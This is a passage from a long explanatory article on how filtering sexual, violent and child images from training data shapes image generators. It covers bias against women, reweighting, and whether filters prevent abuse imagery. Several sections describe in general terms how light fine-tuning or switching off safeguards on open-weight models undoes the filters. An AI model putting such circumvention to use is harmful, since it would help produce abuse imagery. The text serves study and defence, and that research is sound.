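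Girls and teenage women were more likely to pass the filter than males of the same age, but women over 20 were less likely to. The filter dropped captions containing words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" more often than captions with other identity terms. English captions passed more often than captions in other languages, at a rate of 48%.

Hong and colleagues don't claim that the filter rejected anyone because of their identity. Pictures of some groups may come from websites with worse captions, and a filter that checks whether captions match pictures would reject those pictures whoever was in them. The people are missing from the training data either way, but the remedy might be better captions if poor captions are the cause, or a less biased filter if the filter is biased.

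Hong and colleagues also counted some of the material that CommonPool's earlier NSFW filters had missed. Among about 400,000 samples, they found 4,104 from websites that the internet company Cloudflare classed as NSFW, a category that also covers violence and extremism. Of these, 211 had sexually explicit captions, and 11 of those passed the quality filter too. The team chose not to look at the images, so the count doesn't show how many were explicit, but some very probably were.

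*Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reports that a nudity detector had missed-detection rates of 21% and 25% on two of its test sets. Leu and colleagues didn't measure misses, partly because they had ethical objections to downloading and keeping NSFW images, so their audit can't show whether reducing the LAION classifier's errors on women would make it catch fewer explicit pictures.

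### Two causes of unequal removal

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* gives two possible causes of unequal removal. The classifier, or the definition of what it should remove, may be biased, and the web may show women in more sexualised ways than men.

Both effects appear in a simple formula. For any group, let h be the share of its pictures that are harmful, r the classifier's recall and f its false positive rate. The share of the group's pictures that the filter removes is

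removed = h × r + (1 − h) × f.

A group can lose more pictures because either h or f is higher. The invented figures below, which assume 95% recall throughout, show how hard it is to identify the cause from the totals.

| | Harmful share, women / men | False positive rate, women / men | Removed, women / men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures differ | 6% / 2% | 2% / 2% | 7.6% / 3.9% |
| Classifier errs unequally | 2% / 2% | 5.8% / 2% | 7.6% / 3.9% |

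Both rows have the same totals but different losses to false alarms. In the first row, false alarms remove about 1.9% of all pictures of women, roughly the same share as for men. In the second, they remove 5.7%, nearly three times the share for men. A better classifier would fix the second case but leave most of the imbalance in the first.

Leu and colleagues tested only pictures they considered harmless, so their results are evidence of unequal errors. It is still hard to separate a classifier's response to gender completely from its response to bare skin, because harmless pictures of women and men can also differ. If women's holiday photographs show more swimwear than men's, a classifier that responds only to bare skin will flag more women. Mauro's bra test avoids this problem by keeping the person the same, and the LAION classifier's focus on faces also suggests that it responds to something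 other than skin.

Evidence also suggests that the pictures themselves differ. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) cites a Bloomberg finding that 20% of the captions for "Latina" in Stable Diffusion's training data included explicit terms. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports that 85% of a sample of AI-generated pictures of women on the model-sharing site Civitai had an NSFW rating, compared with 74% of those of men. Those pictures reflect what the site's users like to generate, so they are a poor guide to the web in general. They matter more if developers collect them as training data.

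The difference is hard to measure across a whole dataset because the obvious tool, an NSFW classifier, may itself flag women too readily. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, which used one to compare generated pictures of women and men, acknowledges this possibility. Human reviewers would have to check a random sample of each group, including pictures the classifier had passed. With their labels, a developer could estimate h, r and f separately for women and men and know which remedy to try.

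The imbalance could be reversed for violent content. Girrbach and colleagues searched LAION-400M for captions containing any of 63 crime-related words. Among the people pictured in the matching images, men's share was 57% higher than in the whole dataset, Black people's was 51% higher, and Middle Eastern people's was about three times as high. Weapons were also among the topics most strongly associated with Middle Eastern men. Even an accurate filter for violence and weapons might therefore remove an unusually large share of their pictures. The size of that share is hard to estimate from captions, because a news story about a crime may come with an ordinary portrait.

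## How missing images change whom the model draws

Filtering can change whom a model draws even when the prompt is innocent. In 2022, OpenAI compared its filtered and unfiltered GLIDE models and found that, for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, while the filtered model drew almost only men.

The filtered model drew fewer women, which OpenAI called an unexpected side effect. One reason for filtering sexual images was that they could disproportionately harm women, but an article in the AI Incident Database pointed out that drawing fewer women also harms them, by erasure. The filter also changed pictures in ways unrelated to gender. For the prompt "military protest", the filtered model almost never drew guns, according to a caption from OpenAI's post that Bouchard quotes in *How OpenAI Reduces risks for DALL·E 2*.

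### Counting words in the captions

OpenAI's filters used only the images, but every image had a caption, so the company could count caption words to estimate what the filters had removed. It compared how often a few chosen words, such as "parent", "woman" and "kid", appeared before and after filtering. "Woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent.

If OpenAI's figures are changes in each word's share of all captions, a filter that removes 5% of the dataset would have removed about 18% of the captions with "woman" and 11% of those with "man". If the dataset had started with equal numbers of pictures of women and men, about 91 pictures of women would remain for every 100 of men. This is between the two results for the LAION classifier in the audit by Leu and colleagues (82 and 96), although OpenAI's figure also includes correct removals. OpenAI's counts also combine the sexual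 and violence filters. If the violence filter removed more men than women, which is plausible, the sexual filter alone was more unequal than the two combined.

Losses of this size should barely affect how well a model draws women. By the rule that Udandarao and colleagues found, losing 18% of a subject's pictures reduces the model's skill by less than a tenth of what a tenfold increase would add. The losses instead damage the model's defaults. Someone who asks for a female chief executive will probably still get a good picture, but someone who asks for "a ceo" is less likely to see a woman.

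The change in the captions looks too small to explain the change in the pictures. Suppose 20% of the chief executives drawn by the unfiltered model were women. Cutting training pictures of women by 14% and of men by 6% would lower that to about 18.6%, too small a change to notice in a few samples. OpenAI did not publish how many pictures it compared, so chance may have exaggerated the difference. The filter may also have removed businesswomen at a higher rate than women in general. Or the pictures that matter most for "a ceo" may have captions that don't mention gender, in which case the word counts would have missed them.

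### Captions that mention gender and prompts that don't

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that this last problem can distort measurements a great deal. They wanted to know why Stable Diffusion seemed to exaggerate the gender imbalance in its training data. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 pictures with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared these with a sample of 500 training images whose captions named the occupation. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training images, then

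amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|.

A positive result means the generated images are further from an even split than the training images. For engineers, women made up 25% of the training images and 10% of the generated ones, an amplification of 15 percentage points. The average amplification over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points.

But 59.5% of the captions mentioned gender, and none of the prompts did. Captions are more likely to mention gender when the person is unusual for the job: 68% of the captions for female mechanics mentioned it, compared with only 30% for male mechanics. Suppose women are 20% of the mechanics in the training data. Women would then be only about 10% of the mechanics whose captions leave gender out, and those captions are the most like the prompt "a mechanic". A model that faithfully reproduces the share of women in that group will seem to have halved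 it.

Most of the amplification disappeared as Seshadri and colleagues made the comparison fairer.

| Training images in the comparison | Prompts | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | Short, without gender | 12.57 |
| Captions that don't mention gender | Short, without gender | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | Short, without gender | 6.76 |
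| Captions meeting both conditions | Short, without gender | 4.35 |
| Any caption naming the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 |

The last figure slightly understates the amplification, because some captions, such as "female mechanic", specify gender. For captions that don't, the amplification was 2.05 points. Some of the remaining amplification may come from the text encoder, whose effect the team could not separate. The team sorted everyone into women and men with an automatic classifier, so the results don't cover non-binary people.

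This doesn't undermine the GLIDE comparison, because OpenAI gave both models the same prompt and any mismatch with the captions affected both. But it does make the word counts a weaker guide. Counting "woman" covers only captions that mention gender, while what a model draws for "a ceo" probably depends more on captions that don't. If the filter removed women at a higher rate from images whose captions don't mention gender, OpenAI's counts would not show it.

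### How reweighting works

OpenAI explained reweighting, its attempt to undo this shift, using the example of a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs, two thirds of the remaining photographs show cats, so a model trained on them will probably draw too many cats. The developer can correct this by doubling the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) for every dog photograph, which has the same effect as showing the model each one twice.

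Real datasets don't come with labels for every group that a filter might affect. OpenAI therefore used an approach similar to that of Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, which finds the weights without naming any groups. Let p(x) be the density of an image x in the unfiltered data, or roughly how common such images are, and q(x) its density in the filtered data. The developer wants to minimise the average loss L over the unfiltered data but has only filtered images to train on. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) gives

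Σ p(x) L(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × L(x).

Weighting each image x in the filtered data by p(x)/q(x), its probability in the unfiltered data divided by its probability in the filtered data, makes training equivalent, on average, to training on the unfiltered data, as long as q(x) is above zero wherever p(x) is.

The developer doesn't know either density, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. OpenAI drew images equally from both datasets and trained a classifier to guess which one each image came from. Let D(x) be the probability it assigns to "unfiltered". By Bayes' rule, an ideal classifier gives

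D(x) = ½p(x) / [½p(x) + ½q(x)] = p(x) / [p(x) + q(x)].

It follows that 1 − D(x) = q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)], and dividing one by the other gives

D(x) / [1 − D(x)] = p(x) / q(x).

If the classifier's training mix is unequal, the developer also has to multiply by the ratio of filtered to unfiltered images in it.

Dogs make up half of the original photographs and a third of the filtered ones, so D is 0.6 for a dog and the weight is 1.5. For a cat, D is about 0.43 and the weight is 0.75. Each dog therefore counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the original even split. In OpenAI's other example, an image with D = 0.8 gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, because such images are four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data.

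If the filter keeps a share K of all images and a share k of one kind, the right weight for that kind is K/k. For example, if the filter keeps 95% of all images, a weight of 4 means it removed about 76% of that kind. The caption counts imply much smaller corrections, with average weights of about 1.16 for "woman" and 1.06 for "man".

### Why the classifier has to be weak

OpenAI used a simple classifier, a linear probe on a small CLIP model, because it worried that a more powerful one would learn the exact rule the filter had applied. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the image's features, so it can learn broad categories but few fine distinctions.

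The formula shows why that would be useless. A filter either keeps an image or removes it, so every image that survives has q(x) = p(x)/K. The exact weight is then K for all of them, which corrects nothing. The images that need more weight are no longer in the dataset. Choi and colleagues assumed that both datasets contain the same kinds of image in different proportions, but a filter violates this assumption at the level of individual images.

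A weak classifier avoids the problem because it can't distinguish the removed images from similar ones that passed the filter. It might learn only that pictures of women on beaches are more common in the unfiltered data, and so give more weight to those that remain. If it is too weak to learn even this, every weight will be close to 1.

Reweighting could undo the safety filter, a risk that OpenAI's post doesn't discuss. Harmful images that the filter missed are among the remaining images most similar to those it removed, so they may get the largest weights. If a filter keeps 95% of all images but only 5% of the pornographic ones, and the classifier that sets the weights can recognise pornography, the correct weight for each missed picture is 19. The weights would then restore pornography to its original share of the training signal. A linear probe on CLIP may well be able to recognise pornography,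 since LAION built its own NSFW detector by putting a small network on top of CLIP. To reduce the risk, a developer could cap the weights or run the safety classifier again on heavily weighted images. OpenAI reported that the reweighted model behaved more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples, but not whether it also drew more explicit pictures.

### How well reweighting worked

OpenAI fine-tuned its filtered model with the new weights and found that the model's pictures "much more closely matched" the unfiltered model's on the examples that had shown bias. It also repeated the word counts, counting each caption in proportion to its image's weight. The changes caused by filtering became smaller for most of the words it checked.

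OpenAI gives the new reductions for "man" and "woman" as 1% and −1%, and the old ones as 14% and 6%, "respectively". This conflicts with its earlier figures, in which "woman" had fallen by 14%. The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer* reverses the two words, which is probably what OpenAI meant. In that order, "woman" is 1% less frequent than in the original data and "man" is 1% more frequent. Either way, the gap has shrunk from 8 points to about 2.

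The check has some value because the weights came from images alone and the counts came from captions. But OpenAI called the measure a proxy, and it describes the training data, not the generated pictures. Choi and colleagues measured the output of a face generator trained on unbalanced data. Their method reduced the gap between the generated faces and the intended mix by an average of 36.6% when the imbalance involved one attribute, such as gender, and 32.5% when it involved several. Their setting was harder, since they had only a small balanced dataset as a guide, while OpenAI had all its original data. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that the pictures will be nearly balanced because the word counts are.

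Even perfect weights would only restore the bias of the original data. The unfiltered model already drew mostly men for "a ceo", and OpenAI said correcting this was beyond the scope of its method. Choi and colleagues instead target a reference dataset collected to be representative.

### What weights can't restore

If a filter removes every image of some kind, no weight can restore them, because any weight multiplied by zero is zero. The correct weight K/k grows without limit as k approaches zero. Keeping only a few images with enormous weights is little better than keeping none, since each one changes the model sharply whenever it comes up in training. Choi and colleagues suggest adjusting the weights within each batch of training images to limit these changes, though they didn't see the problem in their own tests.

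Counting an image several times also adds no variety. In the cat-and-dog example, the filter keeps 250 of 1,000 dog pictures. Doubling their weight makes them count like 500, but the model still trains on only 250 different pictures. If the filter has removed most pictures of women swimming or dancing, the extra weight may go mostly to portraits of women in offices. The model would then draw women as often as before, but in a narrower range of situations.

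The model may also memorise heavily weighted images more easily. The images that OpenAI's earlier models copied all had near-duplicates in the training data, and multiplying an image's loss has much the same effect as duplicating it. Weights of 1.16 shouldn't cause this, but very large ones might. Copying a photograph of a real person is also more serious than copying a drawing.

### A looser filter

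For DALL·E 3, OpenAI addressed the problem more directly by loosening its broad filters, which it said reduced the model's bias against generating women. In the 2023 system card, the company wrote that it had "lowered the threshold". Lowering a cut-off score would usually remove more images, but OpenAI evidently meant that it removed fewer, because the training set grew.

Loosening a filter avoids the main weakness of reweighting because it restores pictures of women that were removed instead of repeating the ones that remain. How much harmful content returns with them depends on why the filter removed so many women. If most of the removals were false alarms, the developer regains ordinary photographs, but if pictures of women on the web are more sexualised than pictures of men, many of the restored pictures will be sexualised too.

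The same system card contains hints of the second problem. An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew suggestive pictures for harmless prompts, most noticeably of women. One such prompt asked for the shocked face of someone called Sarah, with her mouth open and her arms folded. OpenAI did not attribute these pictures to the looser filter, and it reduced the problem with other measures. It published no figures for the share of women before and after it loosened the filter, so its claim that this reduced bias is plausible but hard to check.

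Later evidence about whom the model draws is mixed. The 2023 card describes the people DALL·E 3 draws by default as disproportionately white, young and female. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports tests of DALL·E 3 and the image generator built into GPT-4o, using prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor". In those tests, DALL·E 3 drew men 86% of the time.

| Prompts for one person | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o image generation |
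|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Black people | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian people | 7% | 2% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% |

Different prompts could account for much of the contradiction over gender. The 2023 description is based on pictures requested by early users, some of whom presumably asked for women. Small changes in wording also matter: in the tests by Seshadri and colleagues, "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced women 9.4% of the time and "A photo of an attorney at work" 65.1%. ChatGPT also rewrites users' prompts for DALL·E 3, partly to make the people in its pictures more diverse, so OpenAI's figures reflect the whole system rather than the effect of a training filter alone.

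### What later system cards report

The 2025 addendum treats bias as something to correct after the main training, when OpenAI planned to add more diverse examples. Its section on bias doesn't mention training-data filters, though the company was still using them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, it filtered its image datasets for explicit content, as it had for earlier systems. GPT-4o's images of people also remained quite uniform. For more than half of the prompts for one person, the model drew the same gender in all 20 attempts.

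OpenAI's 2026 system cards no longer include such figures. The April *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 covers neither demographic bias nor the filtering of training data. The September card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 mentions safety classifiers for training data but not who appears in the pictures. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), published in November with the release of the next version, reports that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools, so even a small shift in the defaults affects many pictures.

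Google publishes no more than OpenAI on this point. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) both list "dataset filtering" among the safety measures, but neither includes figures on representation. The underlying model's training data was filtered for pornographic and violent content, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, which covers a newer model, describes using varied synthetic captions to help the model represent a wide range of concepts accurately. Seshadri and colleagues had suggested rewriting captions to resemble the prompts people actually use. Changing captions could reduce the mismatch between captions and prompts, but it can't restore pictures that a filter has removed.

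### Comparisons still to be made

OpenAI's two GLIDE models remain the most direct test of how filtering out sexual and violent images changes whom a model draws. The published results cover only one prompt about chief executives, one about a protest, and the counts for two words. They don't cover race, skin tone, age, disability, body type, or people who are neither women nor men. They also don't separate the effects of the two filters, so it's unclear whether the violence filter makes some groups of men rarer, as the crime-related captions that Girrbach and colleagues studied suggest it might.

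A better test would need many more pictures, about 13,000 from each model, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of women from 20% to 18.6% at the usual 5% significance level. That is feasible, since Friedrich and colleagues generated 10,000 for each of theirs. Creţu and colleagues made differences easier to see by giving their filtered and unfiltered models the same starting weights and the same order of training data, so that the same prompt and random seed produce similar pictures from both. Their filter removed images of children, and in the matched pictures it changed the apparent age of people drawn for prompts such as "mother".

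Researchers could compare the remedies in the same way, by training one model with a strict filter, one with the same filter plus reweighting, and one with a looser filter. They would have to count both the people and the explicit pictures in each model's output, because reweighting and loosening the filter can each bring back some of what it was meant to remove.

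## Filtering out children to prevent abuse imagery

Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend keeping pictures of children and adult sexual content out of the same training set, because a model may combine the two into new abuse imagery even if it never trained on any. Creţu and colleagues tested removing the pictures of children, using a harmless stand-in for abuse imagery. Their filtered models still generated the stand-in after a few attempts, and a little further training undid most of the protection.

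### What developers have pledged

In 2024, Thorn listed Anthropic, Civitai, Metaphysic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, along with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Stability AI, as committed to its wider set of principles. Polgar (2024), the founder of All Tech Is Human, also lists Amazon in *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*.

Stability AI promised to separate images of children from NSFW images, but didn't specify which it would remove or how many misses would be acceptable. For Stable Diffusion 2, the company had kept the images of children and removed the NSFW images. A developer could also keep both kinds by training two models, one without sexual content and one without children.

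The pledge has little effect on platforms that only host other people's models. According to Thorn's *Safety by Design Three Month Progress Report*, Civitai said it develops no models of its own and so has no training data to clean. Thorn found this consistent with what Civitai had promised, but the separation rule therefore doesn't cover the models users upload to Civitai.

### Finding the children

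US law defines child sexual abuse material as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving someone under 18. Creţu and colleagues used the same age limit, but their definition of "child" also covers drawings, sculptures and pictures that show only part of a child's body, since a model could learn a child's shape from an artwork.

They compared more than 20 automatic ways of detecting children, including age estimators, keyword lists and models that answer questions about a picture. The test images, which people had already checked, came from CC3M, a general collection of captioned web images, and LAION-Face, the part of LAION-400M in which software found a human face. The table gives the detector of each type with the highest recall.

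| Dataset | What the detector uses | Recall | False positive rate | Share of flagged images that show a child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% | 66.7% |
| CC3M | Image | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.0% |
| CC3M | Both | 93.9% | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| LAION-Face | Caption | 67.5% | 7.0% | 56.5% |
| LAION-Face | Image | 86.1% | 7.1% | 62.2% |
| LAION-Face | Both | 92.4% | 13.3% | 48.5% |

Much of the high false positive rate of the detector with 93.9% recall comes from its crude keyword search. It looked for 556 child-related terms in captions, even inside other words, so "brat" matched "celebration". In a closely related detector, matching only whole words lowered recall from 94.0% to 92.1% but also lowered the false positive rate from 32.4% to 15.6%. On the CC3M test images, the cruder search caught about 32 more pictures of children and wrongly flagged nearly 1,400 more images, or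 about 44 for each additional picture of a child.

The team accepted this tradeoff to give filtering the best chance of working. It used the 93.9% detector on both datasets because the best detector for LAION-Face relied on paid services and would have cost an estimated $23,400. The chosen detector caught only 87.3% of the children in LAION-Face and removed about 27% of the images in each dataset.

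| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Share showing children, before | 7% | 12% |
| Pictures of children left after filtering | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Share showing children, after | 0.6% | 2% |

These figures are estimates based on the test images, and 9,800 is a minimum. But the filter left far more pictures of children than the 200 to 700 that Verma and colleagues found a model needs to imitate one person's face. That threshold may not apply to a category as broad as "child". If it did, a filter would need a recall of about 99.6% to leave only 700 pictures of children in CC3M, and 99.98% to do the same in LAION-Face.

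Labelling LAION-Face to find the images of children took eight A100 graphics processors nine days. Training a model on the dataset took four A100s five days, so the labelling used more than three times as much computing. At the same speed, labelling 2 billion images would take about 100,000 processor-hours. Creţu and colleagues put the training of the original Stable Diffusion models at tens of thousands of processor-hours. A developer can label a dataset once and train several models on it, and some detectors need less computing, but the cost is still significant for a small company.

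### How much protection the filter gave

Creţu and colleagues then trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions of both datasets. They used the design of the first Stable Diffusion models, with a pretrained text encoder that they left unchanged. They matched each filtered model closely to an unfiltered one, so differences in the pictures should come from the filter.

Testing whether a model could produce abuse imagery would have been illegal and unethical, so the team tested whether it could draw a child wearing glasses instead. The filter removed pictures of children but not pictures of glasses, just as a developer following this plan would remove pictures of children but not adult sexual content. To draw a child wearing glasses, a filtered model had to combine what it had learned about glasses with whatever it had learned about children from the pictures the filter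 missed.

The team recruited 1,135 people online to judge 2,400 pictures, with about five ratings for each. The raters reported how confident they were that a picture showed a child wearing glasses, and how old the youngest person looked. From the ratings, the team estimated r, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)^n,

and the team reported how many attempts bring this to 95%. The filtered CC3M model needed 12 and the filtered LAION-Face model 9. With better-chosen prompts, the numbers fell to 9 and 7. Even the figure of 12 means that more than a fifth of all attempts succeeded.

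The filter did make the task harder. Raters were less confident that the filtered models' pictures showed a child with glasses, by about two points on a seven-point scale. In the successful pictures, the average apparent age of the people rose from 7.6 to 15.0 years with CC3M and from 7.4 to 15.4 with LAION-Face. After the team adjusted for the pictures' style and quality, the increases were 7.9 and 7.3 years.

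Because of this shift, the number of attempts probably understates how well the filter protected younger children. A picture counted as a success if a rater was even slightly confident that it showed a child, and many of the successful pictures showed people who looked like teenagers. If only pictures of clearly young children had counted, success would have taken more attempts. But the law also protects teenagers, so a model that readily draws them does not meet the safety standard the filter was meant to achieve.

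Light fine-tuning removed most of the difference. The fine-tuned CC3M model needed only one more attempt than the model trained on unfiltered data, and the LAION-Face model needed no extra attempts. The people it drew still looked about three years older than those from the unfiltered models. When the team adapted the models to draw particular real people, the filter made no significant difference. That comparison used only 10 pictures per person from each model and five raters from the team, so it could have missed a modest effect.

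Even a perfect filter would not solve this problem, because fine-tuning can teach a model what the filter removed. To simulate such a filter, the team tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. None of the team's prompts produced the character. After fine-tuning, the model drew it wearing glasses in 87 of 100 pictures, by one team member's count. A cartoon cat is easy to learn for a model already trained on many cats and cartoons, but a model that can draw adults has a similar advantage in learning to draw children.

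The same experiment gives some support to filtering for closed models, which users can't alter. If the training data really contained no images of children, prompts alone might not be enough to produce abuse imagery. But Creţu and colleagues' filter met neither of the standards they set. They say a defence for a closed model should require a very large number of attempts to get around, and a defence for an open-weight model should make altering it about as much work as training a new one.

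### Playgrounds, mothers and women

Children appear in pictures of many other things, so removing those pictures also changes what the model learns about those things. The team had each model generate 50 pictures of a playground, 50 of a mother and 50 of a woman. They repeated the test with a more precise filter, which wrongly removed fewer images but missed slightly more children. The table compares each filtered model with the unfiltered one. Brackets mark changes that were not statistically significant.

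| Change after filtering | CC3M, main filter | CC3M, precise filter | LAION-Face, main filter | LAION-Face, precise filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that "playground" shows one (seven-point scale) | (−0.35) | −0.92 | −2.28 | −1.78 |
| Apparent age of "mother", in years | +12.5 | +13.6 | +8.8 | (+2.9) |
| Odds that "mother" isn't photographic | (×2.4) | ×3.6 | ×3.7 | ×3.4 |
| Odds that "woman" isn't photographic | (×0.9) | (×0.9) | ×2.2 | (×0.6) |

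The filtered LAION-Face model often failed to draw a playground. Every picture in that dataset contains a face, and the faces in playground pictures are mostly children's, so the filter probably removed nearly all of those pictures. More than half of CC3M's images contain no people, so plenty of pictures of empty playgrounds were left to learn from. In a dataset of billions of images, enough playground pictures should remain after filtering in any case.

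The ageing of mothers is harder to avoid. A filter for children removes mothers photographed with young children, and the mothers who remain, photographed alone or with grown-up children, are usually older. A larger dataset filtered the same way would have the same imbalance. Creţu and colleagues also noticed more mothers with head coverings, though they didn't measure this. They write in the introduction that the prompt "woman" also produced fewer young women, but the ratings show no significant change in age for that prompt.

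With LAION-Face, the more precise filter fixed two of the problems. Mothers no longer looked significantly older, and pictures of women were no longer more likely to look like paintings or other artwork. With CC3M, it seemed to cause two new problems: fewer playgrounds, and pictures of mothers that looked less like photographs. The change in mothers may not be new, because the main filter had produced a similar change that just missed statistical significance. The team trained only one model with each filter on each dataset, so small differences between the filters could come from chance in training. The results are much better evidence that removing children distorts related subjects than that one filter distorts them more than the other.

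Average quality scores showed almost none of this. CMMD, a score similar to FID, had a slight but statistically significant decline in quality in two of eight comparisons, both with CC3M.

### How far the results apply

The models were small by commercial standards, trained on millions of images instead of billions and producing pictures only 256 pixels wide. Creţu and colleagues expect larger models to be easier to misuse, because the same detector misses more children in a larger dataset and larger models combine concepts better. The LAION-Face model needed fewer attempts than the CC3M one, but LAION-Face consists entirely of pictures of faces, which may have mattered as much as its size. A company that could afford to check its images by hand might filter them better than any of the automatic detectors.

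Using glasses as a stand-in for abuse imagery is a bigger source of doubt. Glasses are a small addition to a face, while abuse imagery involves whole bodies and poses, so a model might find it harder to combine the parts. If so, the experiment exaggerates what a filtered model could do. The team acknowledges that it can't check this, and that it can learn little from its pictures about bodies or images without faces.

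The experiment also tested only the removal of children. Removing sexual images instead, as Stability AI did, may work differently. Friedrich and colleagues found that filtering reduced nudity more than other harmful output, but Wu and colleagues could still get nudes from Stable Diffusion 2.1. Neither team tested whether a model filtered this way would combine the remaining nudity with children, so the evidence for or against Stability AI's choice is indirect.

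Companies that run closed models rarely rely on filtering training data alone. Suppose a service also checks every generated picture and blocks 90% of the unwanted ones. A success rate of 22% per attempt would then fall to 2.2%, and the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of success would rise from 12 to about 135. Each blocked attempt also gives the company a chance to notice the user and close the account, although Creţu and colleagues warn that abusers are unusually persistent and may use several accounts. A filter that looks weak by itself can therefore still be useful alongside other safeguards, but users of an open-weight model can switch those safeguards off.

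### Why filtered language models resisted better

Filtering has worked much better against fine-tuning in language models. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons. They then tested the models' knowledge with fairly harmless questions on related biology. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of this test, and their general knowledge showed no clear decline.

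The team also trained the filtered models on the missing material for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), and the models still learned little of it. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, whereas Friedrich and colleagues found that fine-tuning an image model on safe pictures made it less safe.

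Several things could explain the difference. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish between knowledge, which consists of precise facts found in a small part of the training data, and propensities such as rudeness, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere in the data. They suspect that filtering works durably only for knowledge. As evidence, they cite Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues, who found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. A child's appearance doesn't fit neatly into either category, but it is closer to a broad pattern than to a set of specialist facts, and a model that has learned what adults look like has already learned most of it.

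The filters also differ in how much material someone would need to restore the ability. O'Brien and colleagues tried to undo their filter with a collection from a set of tests and data that cost more than $200,000 to make. They think such data, more than computing power, could become the main obstacle for an attacker, though they admit that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms. Pictures of children are common, so a filter that removes them lacks comparable protection.

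The two teams also measured success differently. O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers to hundreds of questions, so a model that occasionally got one right would still count as lacking the knowledge. Creţu and colleagues tested whether a user could get at least one suitable picture in several tries. By that measure, filtering fails even if the model has only a weak ability to produce such pictures. This measure is more relevant to abuse imagery because a single picture does harm.

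Text also took less computing to filter than images. A keyword list cleared about 92% of the documents immediately, and a small classifier checked the rest, using less than 1% of the computing that training required. The low recall of the caption detectors shows that captions are a poor substitute for document text, so image developers have to run a model on the images themselves.

The filtered language models could still use the missing information when the prompt supplied it, a gap that resembles the problem with images. Fine-tuning combined with supplied information defeated every defence the team tried. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend filtering as one layer among several. Their models handled only text, so the experiment is at best a rough guide to image models, but it suggests that filtering could work durably for rare and intricate visual content, though not for something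 as common as children.

### What the law lets researchers test

The simplest way to settle the doubts about glasses would be to test whether models can generate child abuse imagery, but most researchers can't legally do this. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (2025), Hanson, a government minister, wrote that companies in the UK were "legally blocked" from such testing or would "face significant legal risk". A tester might commit an offence by inadvertently creating an illegal image, according to *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed. Developers therefore could not check whether their own safeguards worked.

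The UK has begun to change this. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, lets the government create a legal defence for people it has authorised to test whether a technology can produce such material. The section also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government can attach conditions to an authorisation, make breaking them a crime, charge fees and withdraw the authorisation.

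Before anyone can be authorised under the section, ministers must make regulations and Parliament must approve them, a minister told the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities like the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. It doesn't mention university researchers, although the Act's wording is broad enough to include them.

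The Act also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed for abuse imagery, with a maximum sentence of five years. This offence was not yet in force in the version of the Act published in August 2026. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the offence targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose and won't criminalise AI developers. A researcher who altered a model to test whether a filter could withstand the change might still come close to committing the offence, but the testing defence can cover this work.

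None of this helps teams in other countries. Creţu and colleagues, who work in Switzerland, Germany and the United States, report that generating such images is illegal where they are. The law on wholly fictional images varies more from place to place, and *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) discusses how far American and British law diverge. Most researchers will still be able to test only with harmless stand-ins. An authorised British tester could make those experiments more informative by checking, under supervision, whether a model's ability to draw the stand-in predicts its ability to produce abuse imagery.

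## Keeping the data and blocking harm later

Developers who keep harmful images in the training data need another way to stop the model from generating similar ones. They can steer each picture away from unwanted content as it forms, install a safer text encoder, edit the model so that it no longer draws a concept, or check prompts and finished pictures. The strongest of these measures can reduce harmful output more than filtering the training data does, but they also suppress harmless pictures. People who download an open-weight model can leave out most of these measures.

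### Steering the picture as it forms

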